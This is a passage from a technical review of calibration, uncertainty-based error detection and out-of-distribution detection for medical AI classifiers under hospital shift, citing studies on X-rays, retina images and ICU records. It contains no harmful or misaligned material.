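Even the finding of underconfidence rests on little data. Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperatures on 202 images. At the 3.5% pneumothorax prevalence they give for the Stanford data, about seven of these would be positive, so a temperature of 0.8 may not differ meaningfully from 1. They used the same images to choose the best version of each network and to compute the Stanford AUCs, which probably makes those AUCs too high and the drops in AUC at Boston look larger than they were. Surprisingly, the ResNet's ECE for pneumothorax was lower at Boston (2.2%) than at Stanford (8.0%), which they attribute to Boston's higher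 prevalence. But the Stanford ECE was computed from only 202 images in 15 bins, and chance alone raises an ECE when the sample is that small.

The definition of disease also changed between training and testing. When a report described a finding as uncertain, Zhang and colleagues counted it as present in the training data but excluded the case from the Boston test. A network trained on the broader definition could overestimate risk under the narrower one, even if nothing else differed between the hospitals.

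*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) also fitted temperatures below 1, between 0.58 and 0.68, on scans that its networks classified with 98% to 99% accuracy. These temperatures were a poor fit for a harder test set. Scaling lowered the ECE in eight of nine runs, but the Brier score stayed the same or got slightly worse. The two measures can disagree because a few very confident mistakes weigh heavily in the Brier score but can average out within a bin of the ECE. Developers who fit a temperature to easy cases should check more than the ECE before using it on difficult ones.

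### Risk models that use patient records

Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues (2022) tested calibration across hospitals in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. Their logistic regression models predicted death in hospital using 14 characteristics from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, including age, vital signs and laboratory values. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays in a US database, trained a model at each, and tested it at the others. Every training and test sample came from 1,631 stays, and they repeated each test with 100 random samples.

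The predictions were usually too extreme. The calibration slope, which should be 1, had a median of 0.853 across the pairs of hospitals and was between 0.725 and 0.983 in half of the tests. If the intercept were 0, a slope of 0.853 would mean that a predicted risk of 2% corresponds to a real risk of 3.5%, and a predicted risk of 90% to a real risk of 87%.

Only part of this shortfall comes from changing hospitals. The slope at the new hospital was a median of 0.074 lower than the slope on held-out patients from the original one, which is about half of the gap between 0.853 and 1. Much of the rest is probably overfitting, because a training sample of that size contains only about 60 to 140 deaths at the middle half of hospitals by mortality (3.9% to 9.3%). When Singh and colleagues combined hospitals into four regions and used samples of 5,000 stays, the median slope in a different region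 was 0.968. The regional models had both more patients and a greater variety of hospitals, so the study doesn't show which of these helped.

A calibration slope of 1 would not show that the predicted risks are accurate at the target hospital, because a pure prevalence shift leaves the slope unchanged. If such a shift explained the whole difference between 9.3% mortality at the source and 3.9% at the target, the predicted odds of death would be about 2.5 times too high. The error would be smaller if the difference came from characteristics that the model already uses, such as age. The calibration intercept would distinguish these cases, but Singh and colleagues report only the slope.

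They also compared the slopes for African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with those for all other patients. The median difference between the two groups was 0.159 when models moved between individual hospitals and 0.104 when they moved between regions. Pooling hospitals brought the overall slope close to 1 but left a considerable gap between the groups. These figures are noisy because some hospitals had few minority patients.

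*Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* tested other record-based models on outside data and found "probability compression", meaning that the predicted risks were too close together. Singh and colleagues' models usually had the opposite error, so a hospital can't rely on making a new model's predictions less extreme to correct them.

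The largest calibration failure comes from *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which tested five models for predicting chronic kidney disease. After isotonic regression, their ECE was 0.000 at the source. On a sample of intensive care patients, ECE was above 0.68 for every model and the AUCs were close to 0.5. That sample had 100 patients from a practice dataset, and the paper presents the test as an illustration, not an estimate of performance in use. The ECE of zero is also weak evidence of good calibration, because isotonic regression automatically produces that value on the patients used to fit it.

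If the loss of calibration grew predictably with the difference between two hospitals' patients, a hospital could judge the danger before it had any outcome data. The evidence conflicts. Singh and colleagues found only a low correlation between a statistical measure of the difference and the loss of performance. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found a strong correlation between patient mismatch and calibration error in models of outcomes after surgery. The rank correlation was 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. The two studies used different models and patients. Neither result is likely to hold for every kind of shift, since comparing patients' characteristics can't detect a change in how the outcome is defined. The surgical study also warns against relying on one successful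 external validation. A model may be well calibrated at a second hospital because its patients resemble those at the first, and still be badly calibrated at a third.

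## Do uncertainty estimates pick out the cases a classifier gets wrong?

At the source hospital, a classifier's uncertainty scores usually pick out its errors much better than chance, though they miss many. At another hospital, the same scores may work almost as well, or hardly better than choosing cases at random, and the classifier's accuracy and AUC don't predict which will happen. Scores that combine several predictions are not consistently better than the probability that a single classifier already computes.

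### How the scores are computed

The simplest uncertainty score is the confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to the class it predicts. A hospital that wants doctors to check the doubtful cases sends them the cases with the lowest confidence.

Entropy is a common alternative. For a yes-or-no task and a disease risk of p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a risk of 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.1 and 0.9, and 0 at 0 and 1. If the decision threshold is 0.5, entropy and confidence rank patients in the same order, so the hospital would refer the same people with either. With three or more classes the rankings can differ, because entropy also depends on how the probability is spread over the classes other than the predicted one.

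Entropy can mislead when the decision threshold is not 0.5. Suppose a calibrated classifier flags patients at a risk threshold of 0.2. Its flags are false for 70% of patients with a risk of 0.3 and for 50% of patients with a risk of 0.5. Yet entropy is higher at a risk of 0.5 (1 bit, compared with 0.88 at 0.3), so it ranks those flags as less reliable. The probability of the predicted class is 0.3 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, which correctly ranks the first group's flags as less reliable.

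Other scores compare several predictions for the same patient. A random forest already produces these predictions, one from each tree. If 300 of 500 trees predict the disease, 40% of the trees disagree with the forest's answer.

A neural network makes only one prediction for each X-ray, so developers who want to measure disagreement have to produce more. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that learn from the same patients but start from different random weights. Training and running five networks and averaging their predictions takes five times as much computing time as using one. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, normally only during training, to keep it from relying too much on any one signal. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, runs the same X-ray through the network about ten times and averages the results.

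### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

An average risk of 0.5 can mean that every network is unsure or that the networks contradict each other. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, give the standard formula for separating the two. With p₁ to p_M for the risks from M networks, and p̄ for their average,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + model uncertainty

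The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the networks' separate entropies is the data (aleatoric) uncertainty, and the rest is the model (epistemic) uncertainty. Here are four pairs of networks, with the uncertainties in bits.

| Risks from the two networks | Average risk | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
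| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Model uncertainty is zero when two networks both give 0.5, and highest when one gives 0 and the other gives 1. In principle, separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps in deciding what to do next. Training on more patients can reduce model uncertainty, but it won't help when an X-ray is too blurred for anyone to read and the patient needs a CT scan. Band and colleagues use total uncertainty to decide which cases to refer, because either kind can lead to a wrong answer.

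The split is calculated from the ensemble members' predictions and may not match the real cause of the uncertainty. In a forest of fully grown trees, nearly every tree predicts a risk of exactly 0 or 1. Those predictions have zero entropy, so the formula counts nearly all the uncertainty as model uncertainty. But the predictions may differ because 60% of patients with those test results have the disease, and more training data wouldn't change that.

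The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose all five have learned from hospital A's X-rays that a chest drain means pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A patient with a collapsed lung and no drain arrives at hospital B's emergency department, and all five networks give her a risk of 0.02. As the last row of the table shows, the model uncertainty is zero and the total uncertainty is low, so the hospital would not refer her. Training more networks on the same patients would not help, because they would make the same mistake.

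### Measuring failure detection

The failure-detection AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC for the disease compares diseased patients with healthy ones in the same way.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) uses a simulation to show that failure-detection AUC is independent of calibration. Two simulated classifiers give the same 10,000 answers. The first classifier's confidence in each answer equals the answer's true chance of being right, p, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second classifier's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1p, so it is always at least 90%. Their expected calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have a failure-detection AUC of 0.82 because their confidence scores rank the answers in the same order.

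Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a high failure-detection AUC. If a calibrated yes-or-no classifier has confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, it is right 75% of the time, but its failure-detection AUC is only 0.72. Some of its wrong answers have a confidence of 0.9, because calibration means that one in ten answers at that confidence is wrong.

A hospital usually wants to know how many errors remain after it refers the least certain cases to doctors. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong at the source hospital, and the 200 least certain cases include 60 of those errors. Doctors read these 200, and the hospital uses the classifier's answers for the other 800, of which 40 (5%) are wrong. Now suppose the classifier gets 250 of 1,000 cases wrong at a new hospital, and the 200 least certain include 80 of those errors. Then 170 of the other 800 answers (21%) are wrong.

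Referral caught more errors at the new hospital than at the source, but the score was less effective at selecting them. Choosing 200 cases at random would have caught 20 errors at the source and 50 at the new hospital. Using the score caught three times as many at the source, but only 60% more at the new hospital. The classifier's lower accuracy there would have raised the error rate among the remaining cases even if the score had worked as well as it did at the source, where 60% of the wrong answers and about 16% of the right ones were referred. With the same proportions, the new hospital would refer about 267 cases, and 14% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

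The risk-coverage curve extends this calculation to every amount of referral. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier still answers, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, the source curve passes through 10% error at full coverage and 5% at 80% coverage. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate as they remove the least certain cases one by one. A smaller area is better, and if the score is useless, the area roughly equals the classifier's error rate at full coverage.

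Researchers disagree about whether this area is a good measure. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid it for comparing scores, because a more accurate classifier has a smaller area even if its score is no better at finding errors. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, prefer it because it reflects both accuracy and failure detection, which together determine how many unnoticed errors reach patients. A hospital choosing a product needs this combined measure, but the failure-detection AUC is better for finding out why a product does badly.

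Neither measure accounts for what happens after referral. Bernhardt and colleagues note that wrong predictions can mislead even expert readers, so a doctor who sees the classifier's answer may repeat its mistake.

### How well the scores work at the source

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. They kept the network design and training the same wherever possible, so that any differences in results would come from the scores. They also trained most of the networks five times with different random seeds.

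Even the plain probability of the predicted class had a failure-detection AUC above 0.75 on all six datasets, and no other score consistently beat it. Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks (for example, 92.1% compared with 90.2% at recognising organs on CT), but they weren't consistently better at identifying their own errors. Two other network designs gave the same result for the scores the researchers retested. When the threshold was set so that 20% of correct predictions would go to a doctor, a large share of errors were still not referred on most datasets.

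These results mostly describe new patients from the same source as the training data. The exception is the colon tissue dataset, whose training and test images came from different centres.

### What happens at another hospital

Bungert and colleagues tested several of the same scores under changes of site, scanner and disease type. They treated part of each dataset, such as chest X-rays from one institution or particular types of skin lesion, as the target. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, in per cent, on the source data and after the change. ConfidNet is a second network that estimates how much probability the classifier assigned to the true class.

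| Task and change | Plain probability | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new sites | 15.3 → 23.1 | 14.9 → 22.1 | 15.1 → 22.8 |
| Skin lesions, new sites | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| Skin lesions, new lesion types | 0.5 → 49.3 | 0.5 → 49.3 | 0.6 → 51.1 |
| Cells under a microscope, new batches | 13.3 → 32.4 | 12.6 → 31.8 | 21.9 → 61.9 |
| Lung nodules on CT, new nodule types | 6.7 → 12.1 | 5.8 → 11.5 | 5.8 → 15.7 |

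Dropout was the best method overall, but it improved on the plain probability by at most about one percentage point in these tests. ConfidNet was far worse on the microscope images. The largest failure came from lesion types missing from the training data. On average, about half of the answers that remained after removing the least certain lesions were wrong, compared with only 0.5% for the same classifier at the source.

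The images suggest that confidence fails in such cases because some malignant lesions resemble benign ones. When Bungert and colleagues used a New York cancer centre as the target, some of its malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. Benign lesions in the training data have these features, so the network placed some of the malignant ones well inside its benign group, where a score based on distance from the boundary can't flag them.

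No method was reliably best, even within one kind of change. One score beat all the others at the New York centre but did poorly at a hospital in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout hurt with darkened images and helped with brightened ones. A developer who tests several scores at one outside hospital therefore can't assume that the best one there will also be best at the next.

Band and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between countries. They trained networks on 35,126 American photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist, then tested them on 42,670 more American photographs and 2,929 Indian ones. The Indian photographs came from different equipment and were noisier. Their benchmark included Bayesian networks, which replace each fixed weight with a range of plausible values, and ensembles of three networks. One can calculate the share of errors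 in the less certain half of the images from the accuracies they report before and after referral. Referring a random half would catch 50% of the errors.

| Method | Accuracy, US | Errors caught, US | Accuracy, India | Errors caught, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 82% | 86.2% | 55% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 86% | 86.8% | 55% |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3% | 86% | 87.5% | 70% |
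| Bayesian network, a range for every weight | 85.7% | 81% | 84.1% | 75% |

In India, the single network's confidence became nearly useless for choosing which images to refer, even though the network did well by the usual measures of external validation. It lost little accuracy, and its AUC for the disease rose from 87.4% to 92.2%. But when Band and colleagues referred the 70% of Indian images with the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the rest was 85.4%, slightly lower than with no referral. Overall accuracy and AUC could not have shown this, because they don't depend on whether the errors have low confidence.

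The Bayesian network in the last row had the lowest accuracy at the source but kept most of its ability to detect errors. That alone is not a good reason to choose it, because it did worse than the single network in another test. Band and colleagues trained the networks without any severe cases and then tested them only on severe cases. With dropout, accuracy reached 100% once about half the images had been referred, while the single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more of the images to reach the same accuracy. The Bayesian network also gave low uncertainty to some cases of severe disease that it missed. The ranking of the methods therefore depended on whether the country or the severity of disease had changed.

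Ensembles often stay better calibrated than single networks on unfamiliar images (see the section on changes of hospital). In the Indian results, the ensemble was also better than the single network at picking cases to refer, but 30% of its errors were still among the half of cases it was more certain about.

### Vision-language models

Some newer systems, called vision-language models, accept an X-ray together with a written question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested whether uncertainty scores work when one of these models, MedGemma-4B, moves between hospitals. They adapted it with 2,000 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from Boston and tested it on 861 questions about X-rays from Spain. To get a probability, they compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer.

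The failure-detection AUC in Spain was 0.862 for one ordinary prediction, 0.856 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.751 for an ensemble of five adapted models. Referring the 20% of questions with the highest entropy caught about 51 of 74 errors and reduced the error rate on the rest from 8.6% to 3.3%. This is much better than the single retina network's result in India, and it shows that failure detection can still work after a change of country.

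The comparison with the ensemble is less convincing. The ensemble's five members ranged from 52% to 92% accuracy in Spain, and the single model was 91.4% accurate, close to the best of them. On the Boston questions, its accuracy was 80.6%, while the five members ranged from 77.6% to 87.2%, so a developer could not have chosen it in advance. The ensemble was more accurate than the single model there and did better on the risk-coverage curve. The dropout test was also weak because it switched off only 5% of a small added component and hardly changed the predictions.

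In what appears to be the same set of 861 questions, the right answer is "yes" 81% of the time, according to *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026). A program that always answers "yes" would therefore be 81% accurate. The single model is about 10 points better than that, but the ensemble, at 72.6%, is worse.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that a classifier making one prediction per question could answer 88.5% of the Spanish questions with an error of 5%, but they needed the Spanish answers to find the entropy threshold that gives this result. They also tested whether a threshold carries over to new data, but they chose it on one half of the Spanish questions and applied it to the other half. A Spanish hospital with no labelled cases would have to use a threshold from Boston. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend resetting the threshold at each site.

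Rewording a question can also change a vision-language model's answer, as happened for 13% of the questions in Spain. Entropy separated these questions from the stable ones with an AUC of about 0.82, because a small change in wording is most likely to reverse an answer that was already close to the decision boundary. The same referral rule can therefore reduce both wrong answers and answers that change with the wording.

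Many such systems give users only a verdict, with no probability for ranking cases. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what a hospital can do in that situation, testing three models for six findings, including pneumothorax, on X-rays from three institutions. A hospital can label some of its own cases and estimate how often an answer such as "no pneumothorax" is right. But every "no pneumothorax" then gets the same estimate, so the hospital can't use it to choose which of those patients to refer. Estimates from other institutions can also be badly wrong. In one case, they implied that a model would agree with the local labels 97.0% of the time, but it agreed only 60.2% of the time.

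When Yu and colleagues could access the models' scores for "Yes" and "No", the scores predicted whether an answer matched the label with an AUC of 0.796 for MedGemma and 0.743 for CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays. The scores were no better than chance for a third model, LLaVA-Med, which reported no findings in 60,070 judgements when prompted for a description and every finding when prompted with yes-or-no questions. Software had extracted most of the labels from written reports, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

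Combining different models can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) found that an ensemble of six vision-language models cut invented findings on chest X-rays by up to 84.8% but missed more real ones.

### An unreliability score for risk models

Hospitals often use risk models that somebody else developed from patient records they can't obtain. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, proposed a score for this situation that needs only summary statistics from the training data. It compares the model's predicted risk r with a second estimate from a simplified description of the same patients:

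U = |P_G(y = 1 | r) − r|

To get the second estimate, they took the averages and correlations of the patients' characteristics, separately for those who died and those who survived. They used these to generate at least a million imaginary patients of each kind and ran them through the risk model. If a predicted risk of 30% is ten times as common among the imaginary patients who died as among those who survived, and 7% of real patients die, Bayes' rule gives a risk of 43%, so the unreliability score is 0.13.

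One study tested an unreliability score on GRACE, a widely used estimate of the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or similar emergency. In data from 94 hospitals in 14 countries, GRACE underestimated the risk of death for the 1% of patients with the highest unreliability scores (above 0.11), and ranked them by risk less accurately than it ranked other patients. A competing method, the trust score, compares a patient's distance from training patients in the predicted class with the distance from those in the other class. The predictions with the lowest trust scores were about as accurate as the rest.

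The evidence for the unreliability score is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Each test sample had only about 59 patients in the top 1%. The p-values come from comparing 100 resamples of the same patients, so more resamples would lower them without adding evidence. Myers and colleagues also tested a model that predicts stroke in hospital. It again ranked patients less well in the top 1%, but the difference in average error was not significant, and the dataset had only 85 strokes.

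The formula is also limited because it uses the patient's characteristics only through the predicted risk. Two patients with a predicted risk of 30% get the same unreliability score even if one is typical of the training data and the other is very unusual. Selecting patients by this score therefore means selecting certain ranges of predicted risk. Patients whose predicted risks are close together are harder to rank, which may explain some of the lower AUC in the top group.

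For the same reason, the score can't detect a change of hospital. A predicted risk of 30% gets the same unreliability score everywhere unless somebody updates the summary statistics or the death rate. Myers and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't show that a prediction is right, since the two estimates can agree and both be wrong. They tested the score only within one international registry, in which about a third of the patients were women.

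### Does referral help all patients equally?

Referral can reduce the overall error while doing little for some groups of patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 800 from a group that was common in the training data and 200 from a group that was rare. The classifier gets 80 of the common group and 40 of the rare group wrong. The hospital refers the least certain 20%, which includes 160 patients from the common group and 40 from the rare one.

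| Group | Error before referral | Errors caught | Error among remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in training | 10% | 56 of 80 | 3.8% |
| Rare in training | 20% | 10 of 40 | 18.8% |
| All patients | 12% | 66 of 120 | 6.8% |

The overall error falls by almost half, but the error in the rare group hardly falls. Because the hospital refers the same share of both groups, an audit of referral rates would not reveal this. The hospital would have to draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each group, which requires enough labelled patients from the rare group.

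Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested uncertainty scores on intensive care records in *Trust Issues*. Most scores, including those from dropout and ensembles, failed to flag patient groups that were missing from the training data. In theory, these scores should protect patients who were rare in that data. Riley and colleagues note that risk estimates are less certain for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics. An ensemble that captured this uncertainty would refer these patients more often.

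Referral may also help healthy patients more than sick ones. In India, after Band and colleagues referred 70% of the images, the single network's accuracy on the rest was 85.4%, but its AUC was 55.4%, close to chance. This could happen if the network labelled nearly every remaining eye healthy with high confidence, but about 15% of them were diseased. In that case, no doctor would have looked at the diseased eyes, because the network's confidence would have been as high for them as for the healthy ones.

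## Can a classifier recognise a patient or scan unlike its training data?

A classifier's confidence often stays high, or rises, for patients very unlike those in its training data. Methods that model the inputs are better at recognising these out-of-distribution cases, but they usually miss groups that overlap with the training patients. Even a perfect detector would only identify unfamiliar cases, many of which classifiers get right.

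### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Suppose a logistic regression predicts death in intensive care from blood lactate alone, with the logit z = 0.5 × (lactate − 6). A lactate of 8 gives a risk of 73%. If somebody types 80 instead of 8.0, the logit is 37 and the risk is practically 100%, although no training patient had a lactate near 80. The logit depends only on how far the lactate is from the decision boundary of 6, so it can't show whether any training patient had a similar value.

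Many neural networks also behave this way. They consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function. A straight line away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each class's score changes at a constant rate.

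Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training data in almost any direction. The proof assumes that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. Temperature scaling delays the rise in confidence but doesn't prevent it, because the scores still grow without limit after being divided by a constant. In the lactate example, a temperature of 2 lowers the logit from 37 to 18.5, and the predicted risk is still practically 100%.

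The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. It also doesn't apply to every kind of classifier. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which score a case by its closeness to stored examples. When a case is far from all the stored examples, every score approaches zero and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

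A random forest's confidence stops changing, rather than growing, once a measurement passes the highest threshold for it in any tree. If the highest lactate threshold in the forest is 8, patients with lactates of 9 and 80 reach the same leaf in every tree and get the same vote share, provided their other values are the same.

Combining several networks doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that, under a mild condition on the networks, the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction and the disagreement among its members approach constant values as one measurement grows and the others stay fixed. A lactate of 8,000 therefore gets about the same uncertainty as one of 800, whether the networks agree or contradict each other.

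### Tests on intensive care records

Ulmer and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using models that predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They used two databases, one with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and the other with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. They turned 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, into 588 numbers per stay. They judged each uncertainty score by its detection AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

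They first multiplied one randomly chosen number by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. For most models, the detection AUC fell well below 0.5 as the factor grew, so these models were more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones.

In the second test, the researchers left a group of patients out of training and checked whether the models were less certain about that group. The groups included emergency admissions, women, Black patients and people with epilepsy. The scores distinguished only newborns, who differed significantly from the other patients in 70% of the 588 numbers.

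Ulmer and colleagues attribute the failure of ensembles to where their members disagree. Each network draws a slightly different boundary between patients likely to die and patients likely to survive, so averaging them widens the band of uncertainty around the boundary. Far from the boundary, where an unfamiliar patient may well be, the networks still agree. One variant, the anchored ensemble, makes its networks more diverse by pulling each towards a different set of random weights. It did comparatively well on the corrupted records but was slightly worse than an ordinary ensemble at predicting death (an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.847). When trained on the Boston data, it also had some success in recognising patients from the other database, but not when the researchers swapped the two databases.

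### Modelling the inputs instead

A detector can ignore the classifier's answer and measure how far a patient is from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this in standard deviations, allowing for correlation. For two measurements that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ,

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average patient. If she is two above on one and two below on the other, the distance is 6.3, because that combination is much rarer. Developers can compute this distance using either the patient's data or the signals in a network's inner layers.

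Other detectors estimate the density of the training data around a new patient, meaning how common similar patients were in that data. A related method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Because the network learned to do this on the training patients, a large reconstruction error suggests that the new patient is unlike them.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared 7 density-based methods and 17 scores that use a trained classifier, on newer versions of the same two databases. The table gives the detection AUC for an autoencoder and for two scores from a ResNet, one of their three network designs.

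| Training patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many US hospitals | Boston hospital | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.636 |
| Boston hospital | Many US hospitals | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.195 |
| Boston, heart unit | Boston, other units | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.650 |
| US hospitals, Caucasian | US hospitals, other ethnicities | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.513 |
| US hospitals, over 70 | US hospitals, 70 or younger | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.471 |

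The two methods that model the inputs detect data from a different database almost perfectly. The Boston network, however, is usually more confident about the other hospitals' patients than about its own. A transformer, a newer network design, was less overconfident, with detection AUCs of 0.743 and 0.661 in the first two rows. Modelling the inputs doesn't always work, since one density method, a normalising flow, scored a perfect 1.000 in the first row but only 0.318 in the third.

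The low figures in the last two rows may be due to overlap between the groups. A 68-year-old and a 72-year-old can have the same heart rate and blood pressure, and no detector can separate groups that overlap this much. But overlap can't explain every miss. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one value by 10, so that the corrupted records clearly differed from the originals, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.744 on the data from many hospitals. With a factor of 1,000, its score rose to 0.913, while the score for confidence fell from 0.494 to 0.168.

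### Adding the classifier's record on similar patients

A patient can be similar to the training data and still belong to a group that the classifier often gets wrong. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, therefore combine two checks. The density check counts how many of the patient's m values fall outside the borders of the training data:

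density reliability = 1 − (values outside the borders) / m

The local fit check finds the most similar training or validation patients and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. A prediction counts as reliable only if it passes both this check and the density check, which tests whether the patient resembles the training data. For a random forest, the local fit check needs held-out patients or out-of-bag votes, because a forest of deep trees classifies nearly all its training patients correctly.

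Nicora and colleagues trained a random forest to predict death in intensive care using data from men only, then tested it on 3,166 patients, 72% of them women. The forest predicted survival for almost everyone and detected only 31 of the 478 deaths. The two checks accepted 1,424 predictions, all of them correct. A threshold on the forest's own uncertainty accepted 2,139 predictions, including 129 errors, all missed deaths.

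The comparison favours the two checks because they accepted fewer patients, and a stricter uncertainty threshold would also have let through fewer errors. The perfect result is surprising, since the forest detected all eight deaths among the accepted patients but about 5% of the other deaths. Nicora and colleagues call for more experiments. The checks also responded little to the group missing from training, accepting 44% of women and 47% of men.

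The density check also tests each value separately, so it can miss an unusual combination. The patient with high systolic and low diastolic pressure would pass if both values were within the borders, even though her Mahalanobis distance is large.

### Training a detector on example outliers

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation*, trained a random forest to recognise unfamiliar CT scans. They first ran each scan through a network that outlines lung tumours, then took eight crops centred on the area it marked as tumour and extracted deep features, the signals in the network's inner layers. The forest classified each crop as familiar or unfamiliar, and they averaged the eight predictions. They compared this method with the network's confidence and with a forest that used radiomics features of the same regions.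 The table gives the detection AUC.

| Unfamiliar scans | Confidence | Forest, radiomics | Forest, deep features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blood clot in the lung | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.952 |
| Chest, COVID-19 | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.929 |
| Abdomen, kidney cancer | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.998 |
| Abdomen, healthy | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.999 |

The forest with deep features did best on all four, though on the COVID-19 scans it barely beat the network's entropy (0.925). But it had an advantage over confidence and entropy because it learned from examples of unfamiliar scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained it on 40% of the patients and tested it on the other 60%, apparently from the same collections. It may have learned what those collections look like, including the effects of their scanners. The results therefore don't show how well it would flag a kind of scan missing from its examples, and a hospital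 can't collect examples of every kind of unexpected scan.

### Testing a whole batch of patients

A difference between two hospitals' patients can be obvious in a sample of 500 even if it is hard to detect from one patient. Suppose the average age is 60 at hospital A and 65 at hospital B, with a standard deviation of 15 years at both. Using age alone to tell which hospital a single patient came from gives an AUC of only 0.59. With 500 patients from each hospital, the difference in average age is more than five times its standard error.

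Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, built a test for such differences, called hypoRF, from the out-of-bag error. For two hospitals, it works like this:

1. Pool the patients and label each one "A" or "B" by hospital, ignoring the diagnoses.
2. Train a forest to predict the hospital, and average its out-of-bag error on A's patients and on B's.
3. Shuffle the hospital labels at random, train a new forest and compute the same error. Repeat this K times.
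4. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles with a lower error) / (K + 1).

If the hospitals' patients have the same distribution, the forest can do no better than chance, and its out-of-bag error should be about 50%. A lower error is therefore a warning that the patients differ. If the error is 38% with the real hospital labels and between 46% and 55% in all of 100 shuffles of those labels, the p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

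The out-of-bag error is biased upward in small datasets, but this does little harm here because the forests trained on shuffled labels share the bias. If patients have several scans each, the developers should keep each patient's scans together both when they shuffle the labels and when they draw the bootstrap samples.

The forest can also show which variables differ. Hediger and colleagues drew 300 cases from each of two distributions with five variables. The averages were the same, but the last two variables were correlated in only one distribution. The test gave a p-value of 0.0099, and the forest's importance scores picked out those two variables. However, Hediger and colleagues found other tests more sensitive when distributions differ mainly in how their variables depend on each other.

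With enough patients, the test will detect differences too small to matter. It would probably flag almost any two hospitals' X-rays as different, given how easily Rafferty and Rajan's network told public datasets apart. The out-of-bag error is then more informative than the p-value, but even an error near zero shows only that the hospitals' data differ.

### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answers

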